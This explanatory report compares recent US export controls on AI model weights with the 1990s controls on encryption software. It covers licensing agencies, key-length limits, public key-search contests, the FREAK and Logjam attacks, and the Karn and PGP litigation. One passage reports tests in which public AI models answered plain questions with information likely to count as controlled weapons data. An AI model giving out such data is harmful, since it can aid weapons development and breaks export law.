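# Export controls on AI model weights compared with the 1990s export rules on encryption

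## How export controls apply to software and to AI models

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and technical information may leave the country, and who abroad may receive them. The modern American system dates from 1940, when Congress let the President control exports of military equipment. Controls on civilian goods followed after the country entered the Second World War. The United States has twice applied export controls to products that consist entirely of information and can be copied by anyone who holds them. It controlled encryption programs, which scramble messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, in the 1990s, and the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models in 2025 and 2026. The government had dropped most of the encryption controls by 2000. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with its worldwide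 licence requirement for AI models, it announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it removed the requirement in November 2026. A separate order against two named models lasted 18 days.

### Licences and the agencies that issue them

An export licence is a government permit to send a specific item to a specific recipient for a specific use. Most exports don't need one. A company that exports without a required licence risks fines, prosecution and the loss of its right to export.

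The department that licenses an export depends mainly on the item, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The State Department licenses munitions under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department licenses some defence articles and "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods that also have military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), called the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) until 2002, administers the EAR. The Treasury administers sanctions.

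The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application to Commerce and have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. A department that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection. Any department that disagrees with the outcome can appeal to increasingly senior committees and finally to the President. The agencies must finish within 90 days, not counting pauses for requests for more information, but the President has no deadline.

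ITAR and the EAR differ a good deal in strictness, and for software companies in the 1990s the choice of rulebook often mattered more than the wording of any one rule. ITAR exists to keep weapons out of the wrong hands, and it covers whatever is "inherently military in character", whatever the buyer means to do with it. The EAR deal with ordinary commerce, and the government has to give a fairly specific reason for interfering. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter in a long study of encryption policy by the advisory arm of the US science academies, compared the two lists as they then stood:

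| | US Munitions List (ITAR, State) | Commerce Control List (EAR, Commerce) |
|---|---|---|
| What puts an item on the list | Membership of a broad product category | Measured performance |
| Time allowed for a decision | No limit | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as a high likelihood of diversion to a barred country |
| Comparable foreign products | State may take them into account or not | Commerce must consider them |
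| Regular review of the list | Not required | Required |

Exporters of a product on the munitions list normally needed approval for each foreign customer, whereas the government reviewed a product on the Commerce list only once, after which the vendor could sell it abroad.

### The vocabulary of the rules

The first step is to determine whether an activity is an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an *export* as any shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner. An engineer in Ohio who emails a program to a colleague in Munich has exported it, just as if she had mailed a disk.

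A *deemed export* is the release of technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The EAR treat it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A Californian firm that shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a work visa has, under the EAR, exported it to India, and it needs a licence if sending the code there would require one. ITAR is also stricter here. According to *Key Definitions*, Boston College's guide for its researchers, ITAR treats the release as an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed-export licence applications in 2019, about 4 percent of all the applications it received, and about 44 percent of the deemed-export applications concerned Chinese nationals.

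The EAR definition of a deemed export includes source code but not object code. Source code is the text that programmers write and can read, and object code is the machine-ready version that a customer runs. Someone who has only the object code can use the program but will have trouble changing it or learning from it. The State Department made a similar distinction in the 1990s. According to the National Research Council, when the department moved an encryption product to the Commerce list, it usually moved only the object code and kept the source code on the Munitions List.

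Every item on the Commerce list has an *Export Control Classification Number*, or ECCN, a five-character code that shows which controls apply. Encryption software is 5D002, where the 5 stands for telecommunications and information security and the D for software. The short-lived code for AI model weights was 4E091, where the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so BIS classified the weights as know-how rather than as software. Even if an item has no listing of its own, the government can refuse an export because of who will use the item or for what purpose. It can also privately notify a single company that a licence is now required, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*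 (2026).

A *licence exception* is a standing permission to export a controlled item without applying for a licence, if the exporter meets set conditions. In 2014, for example, the ENC exception let a company send certain classified encryption software to private firms in almost any country, but not in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. *Mass-market software*, which shops sell to the general public, has long had lighter treatment. A typical example is a word processor that can lock a document with a password. Casemine's *15 CFR 740.13* (2016) reproduces a version of an exception that covers both mass-market software and publicly available encryption source code. In the 1990s, lighter treatment for mass-market encryption software depended on the length of the key.

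*Published* material mostly falls outside the EAR. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, technology or software counts as published if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. A paper on cipher design qualifies if its author posts it on an open website, if it is in a public library, or if it is handed out at a conference that any interested person may attend. ITAR has a narrower counterpart, the "public domain", which depends on a list of particular channels, such as bookshops, libraries and university research of the kind normally published.

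Two kinds of material stay under the EAR even after publication: encryption software that does not meet certain further conditions, and computer files that a machine tool can use directly to make a firearm or its frame. Both work as soon as someone loads them into the right machine, even if the recipient does not understand them. The same is true of model weights, which is one reason it is harder to decide how to treat published weights than published papers.

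*Foreign availability* exists when buyers can get a comparable item from a non-American source in enough quantity to make the US control ineffective. If a German firm offers an equally good cipher program to the same customers, refusing a licence to its American rival moves the sale to Germany without protecting any secrets. Congress has told the government to consider foreign availability since 1969, and a company can sometimes get a refusal reversed by proving that it exists.

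### What the two products are

An encryption program uses a fixed procedure (the algorithm) to combine a readable message with a key, a string of ones and zeros, into text that looks random. The recipient reverses the process with the matching key. An eavesdropper who knows the algorithm but lacks the key can try every possible key, so the defence is to have too many to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many. Key length is a convenient basis for regulation because it is a single number that roughly measures how much work a spy agency faces.

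Good encryption does not depend on hiding the algorithm, and the programs can be quite short. A competent programmer with a description of the method can write a working version on an ordinary computer. Commercial ciphers are also hard to keep secret. RC2 and RC4, which RSA Data Security treated as proprietary, had both appeared on the internet by the time the National Research Council wrote about encryption in 1996.

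A current AI model is much larger than an encryption program. Its *weights* are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A developer finds them by training the model, which means running vast quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting the numbers a little at a time. A leading developer uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for this, for weeks or months. The finished weights are stored in a file. Anyone who copies the file gets the result without paying for the training, and can then run the model without the developer's restrictions, alter it for harmful purposes or study it to build a competitor, as Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out.

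A copied model is harder to run than to store. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. But to answer questions at a useful speed, the operator has to spread the weights across the memory of several data-centre processors, and serving many users at once takes far more processors. Unlike a stolen encryption program, which worked at full strength on any desktop machine, a stolen frontier model is of little use to someone without these chips. The United States controls the export of the chips separately.

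### A copy, the knowledge behind it, and use over a network

A government that wants to keep software or an AI model from foreigners can try to control copies of it, the knowledge of how to make it, or remote use of it. The law is different for each.

Export controls can apply to a copy of a product or to knowledge about it. Sending someone abroad a disk with a cipher program or a drive with a set of model weights is plainly an export. Knowledge includes source code, design documents, training methods and what an expert might explain to a colleague. It is the reason for the deemed-export rule, and the exclusion for published material matters most for it. Someone with full knowledge of a cipher more or less has the cipher, but someone with full knowledge of how to train a frontier model still needs the chips, data and money to do it.

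Export controls largely do not apply to the use of software over a network. In October 2008 BIS received a letter about whether the EAR applied to cloud computing, in which customers run their own jobs on a provider's machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered that the service itself fell outside the regulations, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. A provider therefore did not have to ask its customers' nationality. But a provider that sent out controlled software or unpublished manuals to help people connect would be exporting those, and a separate rule required a licence for any service that the provider knew would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

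The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the same reasoning to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which concerned programs that customers used on a server and never downloaded. BIS concluded that no software leaves the country, because the foreign user sends data in and gets processed data back. The programs included some of the more sensitive encryption software. A company needed a licence to send this software to many foreign governments, but officials of those governments could use it on an American server without one.

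BIS added in that opinion that there might still be an export of *technology*. This hardly matters for a cloud word processor, but it may matter for an AI model, because the model's answers can contain controlled knowledge. Just Security describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute put straightforward questions to publicly available models from four leading American developers. Each model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data under ITAR for at least one category of weapon. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, so the tests are a proof of concept and do not measure how serious the leak is. If the legal argument is correct, a company that sells remote use of a model may sometimes be exporting knowledge without meaning to. When the article appeared, neither State nor Commerce had issued authoritative guidance on this.

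The encryption disputes of the 1990s were mostly about distributing copies of software and sharing knowledge, because vendors shipped programs for customers to run on their own computers and researchers wanted to publish source code. Developers of closed-weight AI models keep the weights and sell access to the model. A customer in Paris can use such a model without ever receiving the weights, so a licence requirement on the weights alone does not cover that use. The requirement matters mainly when the developer wants to place a copy in a foreign data centre or give one to a foreign partner.

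The government has since moved towards controlling access itself. Its June 2026 directive to the developer Anthropic barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using two models. In November 2026 BIS turned to remote use of advanced chips, which it said should not become a way round the limits on shipping them. Its method was fairly traditional. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the licence requirement attaches to the export or transfer of the chips, and it applies when the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

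### The two histories in dates

Encryption, 1992 to 2000:

- **1992:** After an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, mass-market programs that use RC2 or RC4 with 40-bit keys pass to the Commerce Department's jurisdiction.
- **1995:** The government proposes to move software with 64-bit keys to Commerce as well, on condition that an approved party holds a copy of the key.
- **30 December 1996:** BXA issues an interim rule that takes over commercial encryption from the Munitions List, as *Encryption* (2002), a chapter of a government report on foreign policy controls, records.
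- **January 2000:** Commerce frees most commercial encryption products from individual licensing.

AI models, 2023 to 2026:

- **1 November 2023:** The Federal Register publishes President Biden's executive order on AI.
- **15 January 2025:** Commerce issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which includes a licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The main compliance date is 15 May, according to the congressional auditor GAO.
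- **13 May 2025:** Commerce announces that it plans to rescind and replace the rule, as the law firm Pillsbury recounts.
- **12 June 2026:** The government orders an end to foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disables both models for all customers, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports.
- **30 June 2026:** Commerce lifts the restrictions, as Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports.
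- **19 November 2026:** A new BIS rule removes ECCN 4E091 and most of the January 2025 rule, and adds the control on remote access to chips.

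## Encryption as a munition and the limits on key length, 1976 to 1998

Until the 1970s, soldiers, diplomats and spies had the best encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the American government's own, kept most of what it knew about encryption secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met set up a secret key over an open line. A year later the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) to protect its own unclassified data. IBM had designed the cipher, and NSA had recommended changes to it. The original version had a 128-bit key and the final one had a 56-bit key, which weakened the cipher considerably, according to the National Research Council. Banks and other businesses adopted DES anyway, and by 1986 NSA had certified more than 400 products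 that used it.

NSA had also hoped to control research. Diffie and Landau (2000) recount in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the agency wanted a committee of the American Council on Education to recommend legal limits on what cryptographers could publish. The committee proposed only that authors could submit their papers voluntarily. Export law gave the agency far more influence over products than it had over research.

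### Category XIII(b)

Encryption came under Category XIII of the US Munitions List, "Auxiliary Military Equipment". Paragraph (b) covered any cryptographic system, circuit or software that could keep information secret. The text, which the National Research Council reprints, set no minimum strength, so it covered a student's homemade cipher program as well as a military radio. The State Department and NSA interpreted the rules to cover even products without encryption if the maker had provided a way for users to add their own, though the regulations do not mention such products.

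The paragraph made nine exceptions, most of which depended on what a product was for. Equipment for bank transactions could use encryption of any strength. Officials accepted that the world's financial system needed it, and banks were then the main civilian customers. Other exceptions covered pay-television receivers, simple voice scramblers and antivirus software. Products that only checked passwords or proved that nobody had altered a message were also exempt. These products did not hinder eavesdroppers, because they left messages readable.

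Authentication was hard to separate from secrecy in practice because one algorithm can often provide both. Kerberos, a program that verifies the identity of users on a network, could also encrypt their traffic. To avoid falling under the export rules, most sites that distributed Kerberos removed all its cryptographic source code, including the part it needed to verify identities.

Every export of a product outside the exceptions needed approval from the State Department, which NSA advised. Until 1983 each sale needed its own licence. After that, a vendor could get one licence to supply a foreign distributor, who could resell to many customers. Diffie and Landau give two reasons why the procedure suited commerce badly. Approval took weeks or months, often longer than a company allowed for buying even a major system. The exporter also had to name the final customer, and manufacturers who sold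 through several layers of resellers often did not know who that was.

Officials were more lenient than the written rules, and usually let American-controlled firms abroad, and banks of any nationality, have DES or something stronger for their own use. But the practice was unwritten, and vendors could not easily find out in advance whether a given customer qualified. The National Research Council heard that intruders had broken into a multinational's support office in China and apparently copied papers and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but a Chinese company owned the site, so the unwritten exemption did not readily cover it. Another company wanted to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Its government contacts promised quick, routine approval, but more than a year later it was still waiting. Americans who travelled with encryption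 on a laptop needed a temporary export licence until February 1996, two years after the government had promised to end the requirement.

NSA measured the delays differently, counting from the day a formal application arrived, after which a decision usually took a few weeks. But before applying, the vendor had often spent months negotiating with the agency over what the product would contain. These negotiations were part of the purpose of export controls, which the council concluded served both to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government watch and influence what companies were developing. The reasons for some refusals were classified, so vendors were not told them, and they had no independent body to appeal to.

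### The 40-bit agreement of 1992

A company could try to avoid repeated licensing by asking the State Department to transfer jurisdiction over its product to the Commerce Department. From 1990, State considered such requests for mass-market software case by case. Software makers wanted a more predictable process, and their trade body, the Software Publishers Association, negotiated one with the first Bush administration. Reason's *Code Words* (1992) dates the agreement to 17 July 1992.

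The agreement offered a fast transfer to Commerce for mass-market programs that encrypted data with RSA Data Security's RC2 or RC4 and a 40-bit key. Buyers had to be able to install the program without much help, and it had to meet several technical conditions:

- It could not pass the same data through both ciphers, which might have given more than 40 bits of protection.
- Users could not alter the encryption or the handling of keys.
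- If it used a public-key method to exchange the secret key, the public key could have no more than 512 bits.

A 512-bit limit on public-key systems is less generous than it sounds next to a 40-bit limit on conventional ciphers, because the two key lengths measure different things. An attacker must try a good conventional cipher's keys one after another. Public-key systems rest on mathematical problems that have shortcuts, such as factoring a very large number, so their keys have to be at least ten times as long for the same protection.

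The State Department checked each program with a "vector test". It sent the vendor sample data and a random key, and the vendor encrypted the data with the program. If the result matched the correct answer, the program qualified automatically. The department published the conditions in its own newsletter, *Defense Trade News*, rather than in the Federal Register, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

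The National Research Council found no analytical basis for the figure of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. Diffie and Landau doubt that either side liked it. A 40-bit key was too weak to protect a product plan for its useful life, let alone a personnel file. But even weak encryption can be a serious nuisance to an intelligence agency that collects messages in bulk. The agency has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording, which is hard if it must first break a cipher. Encryption marks messages as interesting when only a few people use it, but when many do, the agency's disks fill up with material it has not read.

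Critics objected at once. In *NSA allows encryption*, Garfinkel quotes a policy analyst who said that 40-bit keys would give users a false sense of security. He also reports an estimate that a computer executing 100 million instructions a second could break such a key in a year. The head of system software at the computer maker NeXT estimated that a few hundred of its workstations could break one in a day. DES remained barred from mass-market exports. Many observers outside government concluded that NSA would clear only what it could already read. The National Research Council did not find this persuasive as a general argument, because it would make any level NSA accepted suspect and so rule out any agreement.

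### Two editions of one program

Vendors could now sell software with 40-bit encryption almost everywhere and software with stronger encryption at home. Netscape did both with its web browser, Navigator. The boxed edition, sold in the United States and Canada, offered RC4 with a 128-bit key, DES, and triple-DES. The edition that anyone could download had only export-grade encryption, because the downloader might be in another country. Downloading was so much more convenient that far more Americans used the weak edition than the strong one.

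Netscape could not be sure how to put the strong edition online legally. In a March 1994 letter, the State Department had told a lawyer that a website could post encryption software if it admitted only users in the United States and Canada. The site could instead keep the software in a directory whose name changed every few minutes, and publish the current name beside a notice that the software was for users in those two countries. The letter did not bind the department, even towards the lawyer who received it.

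Microsoft shipped version 4 of Windows NT, its operating system for businesses, to customers everywhere with a 40-bit encryption module. Americans could replace the module with a stronger one, but the council expected that many would not bother. Programming a second version costs relatively little; most of the expense is in manufacturing, marketing and supporting two products. Selling a stronger domestic edition also makes it obvious to foreign customers, who accounted for about half of the industry's sales, that theirs is weaker.

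The council concluded that export controls had weakened the encryption in many products sold inside the United States, where the law set no limits on encryption. The FBI told the council much the same. Diffie and Landau go further and argue that officials came to use the controls at least as much for their effect at home as for their effect abroad. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in looser rules. The FBI's testimony supports their claim about the domestic effect but does not settle whether officials used the controls for that purpose. Customers were also partly responsible, because few asked for strong encryption. With more demand at home, separate domestic products would have been profitable for vendors.

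### How much work a longer key adds

A key of *k* bits has 2^*k* possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion and a 56-bit key has about 72,000 trillion, which is 2^16, or 65,536, times as many. An attacker who can test *r* keys a second needs 2^*k*/*r* seconds to try them all, and on average finds the right one in half that time.

A fast workstation of 1995 could test about 33,000 RC4 keys a second, so it would need a little over a year to try every 40-bit key. This roughly matches the 1992 estimate that Garfinkel reports. Diffie and Landau later stated that a personal computer of 1992 could have done it in "a month or so", which seems too fast. The same workstation would have needed some 69,000 years to try every 56-bit key, if testing each key took equally long.

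Such figures made 56 bits look very safe because they assume a single machine. A key search is very easy to divide among computers, since each can try its own range of keys without communicating with the others, so a thousand computers take a thousandth of the time. Chips also improved quickly. By the usual rule of thumb, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled every 18 months, and each doubling offset one bit of key length.

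### The public key searches

Outsiders began publicly testing the 40-bit limit in 1995, and by early 1999 they had found a 56-bit key in less than a day.

| Date | Key | Who found it | Machines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40-bit RC4 | Damien Doligez | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| January 1996 | 40-bit RC4 | A student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | One graphics computer costing $83,000 | 8 days |
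| January 1997 | 40-bit RC5 | Ian Goldberg | About 250 idle workstations | 3.5 hours |
| February 1997 | 48-bit RC5 | Germano Caronni and helpers | 3,500 computers | 312 hours |
| Early 1998 | 56-bit DES | Internet volunteers | About 50,000 processors | 39 days |
| July 1998 | 56-bit DES | Electronic Frontier Foundation | One purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56-bit DES | The same machine, with volunteers worldwide | Not itemised | Nearly 23 hours |

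The target in 1995 was SSL, the protocol Netscape's browser used to protect credit-card numbers and other data sent to websites. Hal Finney, a contributor to an internet mailing list on cryptography, posted a recording of an export-grade session in which a fictitious customer ordered software from Netscape's online shop. Doligez, who worked at the French research institute INRIA, wrote a quick program to divide the search for its key among nearly all the machines he had access to, whose usual users were mostly on holiday. Together they tested about 850,000 keys a second and found the right one after covering slightly more than half of the possibilities, about two hours after another group had found it.

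Doligez argued in an announcement that exportable SSL was meant to be weak enough for governments to break and strong enough to resist amateurs, and that it "fails on the second count". A poster called That Whispering Wolf forwarded the announcement to a computer-security mailing list in *SSL message broken* (1995).

Netscape answered that Doligez had used 120 computers for eight days to read a single message, and that the next message would take just as long. It estimated the cost of the computing time at about $10,000, according to the news report *WhiSSLing in the Dark* (1995), and pointed out that thieves had cheaper ways to get credit-card numbers. Doligez agreed that the technical implications were slight. Netscape was probably right about the thieves in August 1995, but the attack soon became less expensive. Before the end of the month, a group of volunteers broke a second SSL message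 in under 32 hours.

In January 1997 RSA Data Security opened a key-searching contest. It published messages encrypted with keys of several lengths and offered $1,000 for solving the weakest. The company sold encryption and stood to gain from looser export rules, but this does not affect the result, because anyone could check the answer. Goldberg (1997) announced the solution in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* on the day the contest opened. He was a graduate student at Berkeley and had tested 100 billion keys an hour on the university's idle workstations. In the three and a half hours he needed, he would have covered only about a third of the possible keys. He was somewhat lucky, but searching the whole range would have taken only 11 hours. His success did not depend on Berkeley's equipment. According to a record of such searches that Clayton compiled at Cambridge, a group organised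 over the internet from Zurich found the same key a few minutes later with about 1,200 machines.

The Zurich group, which Caronni had started with other graduate students, then attacked the 48-bit message. The extra eight bits multiplied the number of possible keys by 256. Neumann (1997) reported in *48-bit RC5 code broken* that the group needed 13 days and tested up to 1.5 trillion keys an hour.

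Breaking DES took a larger group of volunteers. A group coordinated by the programmer Rocke Verser won the first DES contest in June 1997. The second, in early 1998, used some 50,000 processors, and the volunteers searched about 85 percent of the keys before they found the right one, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Brute Force Attacks on DES*. With average luck they would have finished in a little over three weeks instead of 39 days. O'Reilly, a technical publisher, put the number of volunteers in these contests at up to 22,000.

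A search that needs thousands of volunteers cannot be kept quiet, so nobody could use it to read a real secret message. American officials could still maintain that DES was safe in practice. They said that even governments could not break it, or would need months and multimillion-dollar computer networks to read one message. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group in San Francisco, built its machine to prove them wrong.

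The design was fairly simple. An ordinary personal computer controlled more than 1,800 custom chips on 27 circuit boards, mounted in six old Sun computer cabinets. Each chip contained 24 small search units, and each unit worked through its own range of keys. A unit decrypted a piece of the message with one key after another until a result looked like ordinary text, then stopped while the personal computer tested that key more strictly. The searcher therefore did not need to know any of the message, only what kind of text to expect. According to Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed*, most of the budget went on research and design, so a second machine would have cost much less.

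At 88 billion keys a second, the machine covered about a quarter of the possible DES keys in 56 hours. A complete search would have taken nine and a half days, and an average search nearly five. At the same speed, it would have tested every key of a 40-bit cipher in under 13 seconds. The following January, the machine and a worldwide team of volunteers together tested more than 240 billion keys a second and won the next contest in nearly 23 hours, as EFF (1999) announced.

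### The recommended lengths and the official limits

Cryptographers had predicted most of this. Seven of them, among them Diffie and the designer of RC4, Ronald Rivest, met in Chicago in November 1995 to work out how long a key should be. The Business Software Alliance, which was campaigning against the export controls, supported the meeting. Their report, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, asks how quickly attackers with different budgets could find a key:

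| Attacker's budget | Equipment | 40-bit key | 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | One reprogrammable chip | 5 hours | 38 years |
| $10,000 | Reprogrammable chips | 12 minutes | 556 days |
| $300,000 | Custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million | Custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |
| $300 million | Custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds |

If the $400 chip ran continuously for three years, breaking each 40-bit key would cost eight cents. A few months earlier, Netscape had put the cost at $10,000. Blaze and colleagues recommended keys of at least 75 bits to protect data in use at the time from the richest attackers. They recommended at least 90 bits for new systems because data might have to stay secret for 20 years, and improvements in computing power over that time would offset about 14 bits of key length.

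These calculations overestimated what an attacker could build with custom chips. EFF's machine cost almost as much as the one in the $300,000 row but needed nearly five days to find an average DES key, rather than three hours. The error makes little difference to the recommendation, because a 40-fold slowdown equals the effect of adding between five and six bits to the key, and DES was 19 bits short of the 75 that Blaze and colleagues wanted.

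The report also found that encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key. The export editions were therefore not noticeably cheaper or faster for customers.

Every official limit was out of date when the government set it, or soon afterwards. In 1992, when officials agreed to 40 bits, people in the industry already expected a few hundred workstations to break such a key in a day. Forty bits was still the general limit for mass-market software at the end of 1996, sixteen months after Doligez's search. Commerce then took over the controls and began to allow 56-bit exports by companies that agreed to develop key recovery, which lets an authorised party obtain the key. Volunteers broke DES about six months later. The Bureau of Export Administration dropped the key-recovery condition in a rule of 31 December 1998, more than five months after EFF's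 machine had found a DES key and less than three weeks before the 23-hour search. In September 1999 the Clinton administration announced that it would allow keys of any length after a technical review, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). Until then, the administration had never offered the 75 bits that Blaze and colleagues considered the minimum in 1996.

For NSA, keeping the limit below what cryptographers advised was deliberate. The limit was meant to keep foreign messages readable, and a 75-bit key would have kept the agency out as well. Doligez had stated the relevant test, which was whether a key could stop amateurs without stopping governments. The table suggests that a 56-bit key came close to passing in 1995, when someone with $400 would have needed 38 years to find one and an agency with $300 million would have needed seconds. A 40-bit key failed because even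 amateurs could break it. By the time the government allowed 56-bit exports generally, a small charity could break DES too. Any fixed limit would eventually have failed this test, because progress in chips took away another bit of protection every 18 months, and officials took six years to move from 40 bits to 56.

### Export-grade encryption in 2015

The weak ciphers stayed in use long after the rules that had required them. When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the website a list of the ciphers it supports, and the website chooses one. In the 1990s these lists had to include export-grade ciphers so that an American website could connect to a foreign customer's browser. After the government relaxed the rules in 2000, many programmers left the old options in place, which seemed harmless.

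In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, short for "Factoring RSA Export Keys". An attacker between a browser and a website altered the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The website replied with a 512-bit public key, the longest that the 1992 conditions allowed. Because of programming errors, browsers from Apple and others accepted this weak key even though they had not requested it. The attacker could factor a 512-bit number within hours on rented computers, and could then read or change the traffic. NSA's public website was among those that still offered the weak keys.

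Two months later another group published Logjam, a similar attack on the key-exchange method that Diffie and Hellman had invented in 1976. This time the flaw was in the protocol itself, so even a browser without programming errors was vulnerable. Many websites also used the same 512-bit number for their exchanges. After about a week of computing on that number, an attacker could break each new connection that used it in roughly a minute. Browser makers responded by refusing such short keys. Until then, even Americans with up-to-date software were at risk, although the export limits had never applied to them.

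## Published encryption source code and the courts, 1991 to 2000

The limits on key length mainly affected companies that sold finished products. A smaller group of programmers and academics wanted to give encryption code away, and they expected publication to free it from export control, as it does most technical information. The government did not apply this exemption to encryption programs until January 2000, although it let people export the same programs printed on paper. Three of those affected sued the government.

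According to Judge Richey (1996) in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, the first case to reach a ruling, the State Department relied on ITAR's distinction between "technical data" and defence articles. The "public domain" exemption covered only technical data, such as designs and instructions. Category XIII(b) listed cryptographic software by name, beside cipher machines, so the department classed a program as a defence article. On that reading, a cipher program stayed on the Munitions List even if it was given away.

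### PGP

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) for free in 1991. It let ordinary people encrypt their email with public-key cryptography, and from its second version it used a cipher with a 128-bit key. Other people posted it on the internet, and copies soon appeared abroad.

Federal prosecutors investigated whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Prosecutors dropped the matter in January 1996 without charging him, so no court ruled on whether someone who releases a program in the United States is responsible when it leaves the country. Zimmermann later gave written evidence for Phil Karn and Daniel Bernstein, whose cases were heard in court.

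### A book and a disk

Karn was a network engineer at Qualcomm, acting on his own behalf. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included the source code of several strong ciphers. Within three weeks the department answered that the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department said it was a defence article. He appealed twice within the department. Officials had 30 days to answer each appeal (Karn, 1999, *The Applied Cryptography Case*), but they took almost four months to answer the first and more than six to answer the second.

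Karn sued the State Department in September 1995, and Judge Charles Richey ruled against him the following March. Congress had barred the courts from reviewing what the department put on the Munitions List, so only Karn's constitutional claims remained. Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech covered the source code. He upheld the export control anyway, because the government wanted to stop foreigners from hiding their messages and did not object to any idea in the code. American courts call such a rule content-neutral and uphold it if it serves an important interest and restricts no more speech than it has to.

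Karn objected that foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet, so a control on the disk protected nothing. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy and declined to review it.

Karn also argued that it was irrational to control the disk but not the book. On this claim, the government needed only a reasonable fit between its rule and its purpose. Richey found one because the code in the book had to be typed or scanned, and Karn had conceded that someone with the book needed more time and effort to start encrypting than someone with the disk. But once one reader abroad has typed in the code, everyone else can copy the result as easily as they could have copied Karn's disk.

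### The rules of late 1996

In November 1996 the President ordered non-military encryption moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce list. The EAR did not normally cover published software, so the move could have freed the code on Karn's disk from export controls, but the order prevented this. Clinton (1996), in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, declared that the government had to control encryption software because of its "functional capacity", whatever "informational value" it might have, and that officials should not treat it as "technology".

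This reasoning separates what a text tells a reader from what it does in a machine. The two are hard to separate in source code, because a programmer can both study it and turn it into a working program with a few keystrokes.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put the order into effect on 30 December. Encryption software lost the exclusions that other software had for publication, basic research and university teaching. Posting a program on a website that foreigners could reach now counted as an export, unless the site checked that each computer requesting the program was in the United States, warned the user about the export rules, and made the user acknowledge the warning. The bureau was more lenient with encryption code than with other software in one respect, since giving the code to a foreign national inside the United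 States was not an export unless the recipient was an embassy or affiliate of a foreign country.

The export rules still did not cover printed source code, but they required a licence for the same code on a disk or CD-ROM. The bureau recognised this weakness and reserved the option of controlling printed code that a scanner could read.

In 1997, Zimmermann's company, PGP Inc., openly used the gap in the export rules by printing the source code of PGP 5.0 as a set of books, which were legally exported. It laid out the pages so that scanning software could read them and detect its own mistakes. Volunteers in several European countries, coordinated from Norway by Ståle Schumacher, scanned the pages, corrected the errors and released an international edition that anyone could download. The licence requirement for electronic code therefore delayed the program's legal arrival in Europe but did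 not prevent it.

The new rules also disrupted Karn's case, taking effect eleven days before an appeals court heard it. In January 1997 the court sent the case back for a lower judge to consider the rules, without deciding the constitutional questions. The Commerce Department then refused Karn's request, as the State Department had.

In February 1999 a new judge, Louis Oberdorfer, ordered a hearing limited to whether the disk and the printed code differed materially for someone who wanted a working encryption program (*Karn v. United States Department of State*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia). The hearing would have tested the factual basis for treating paper and disks differently, which Richey had accepted largely because Karn conceded it. But the government allowed the code to be exported in January 2000, and Karn let the court dismiss the case as moot (Karn, 2000, *The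 Applied Cryptography Case*).

### Bernstein v. United States

Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he noticed that the State Department controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions. A one-way hash function reduces a file to a short fingerprint from which nobody can recover the file. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd, because a programmer could easily build a cipher from a hash function. To prove the point, he wrote Snuffle, a program that turned a hash function into a cipher. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything on its own.

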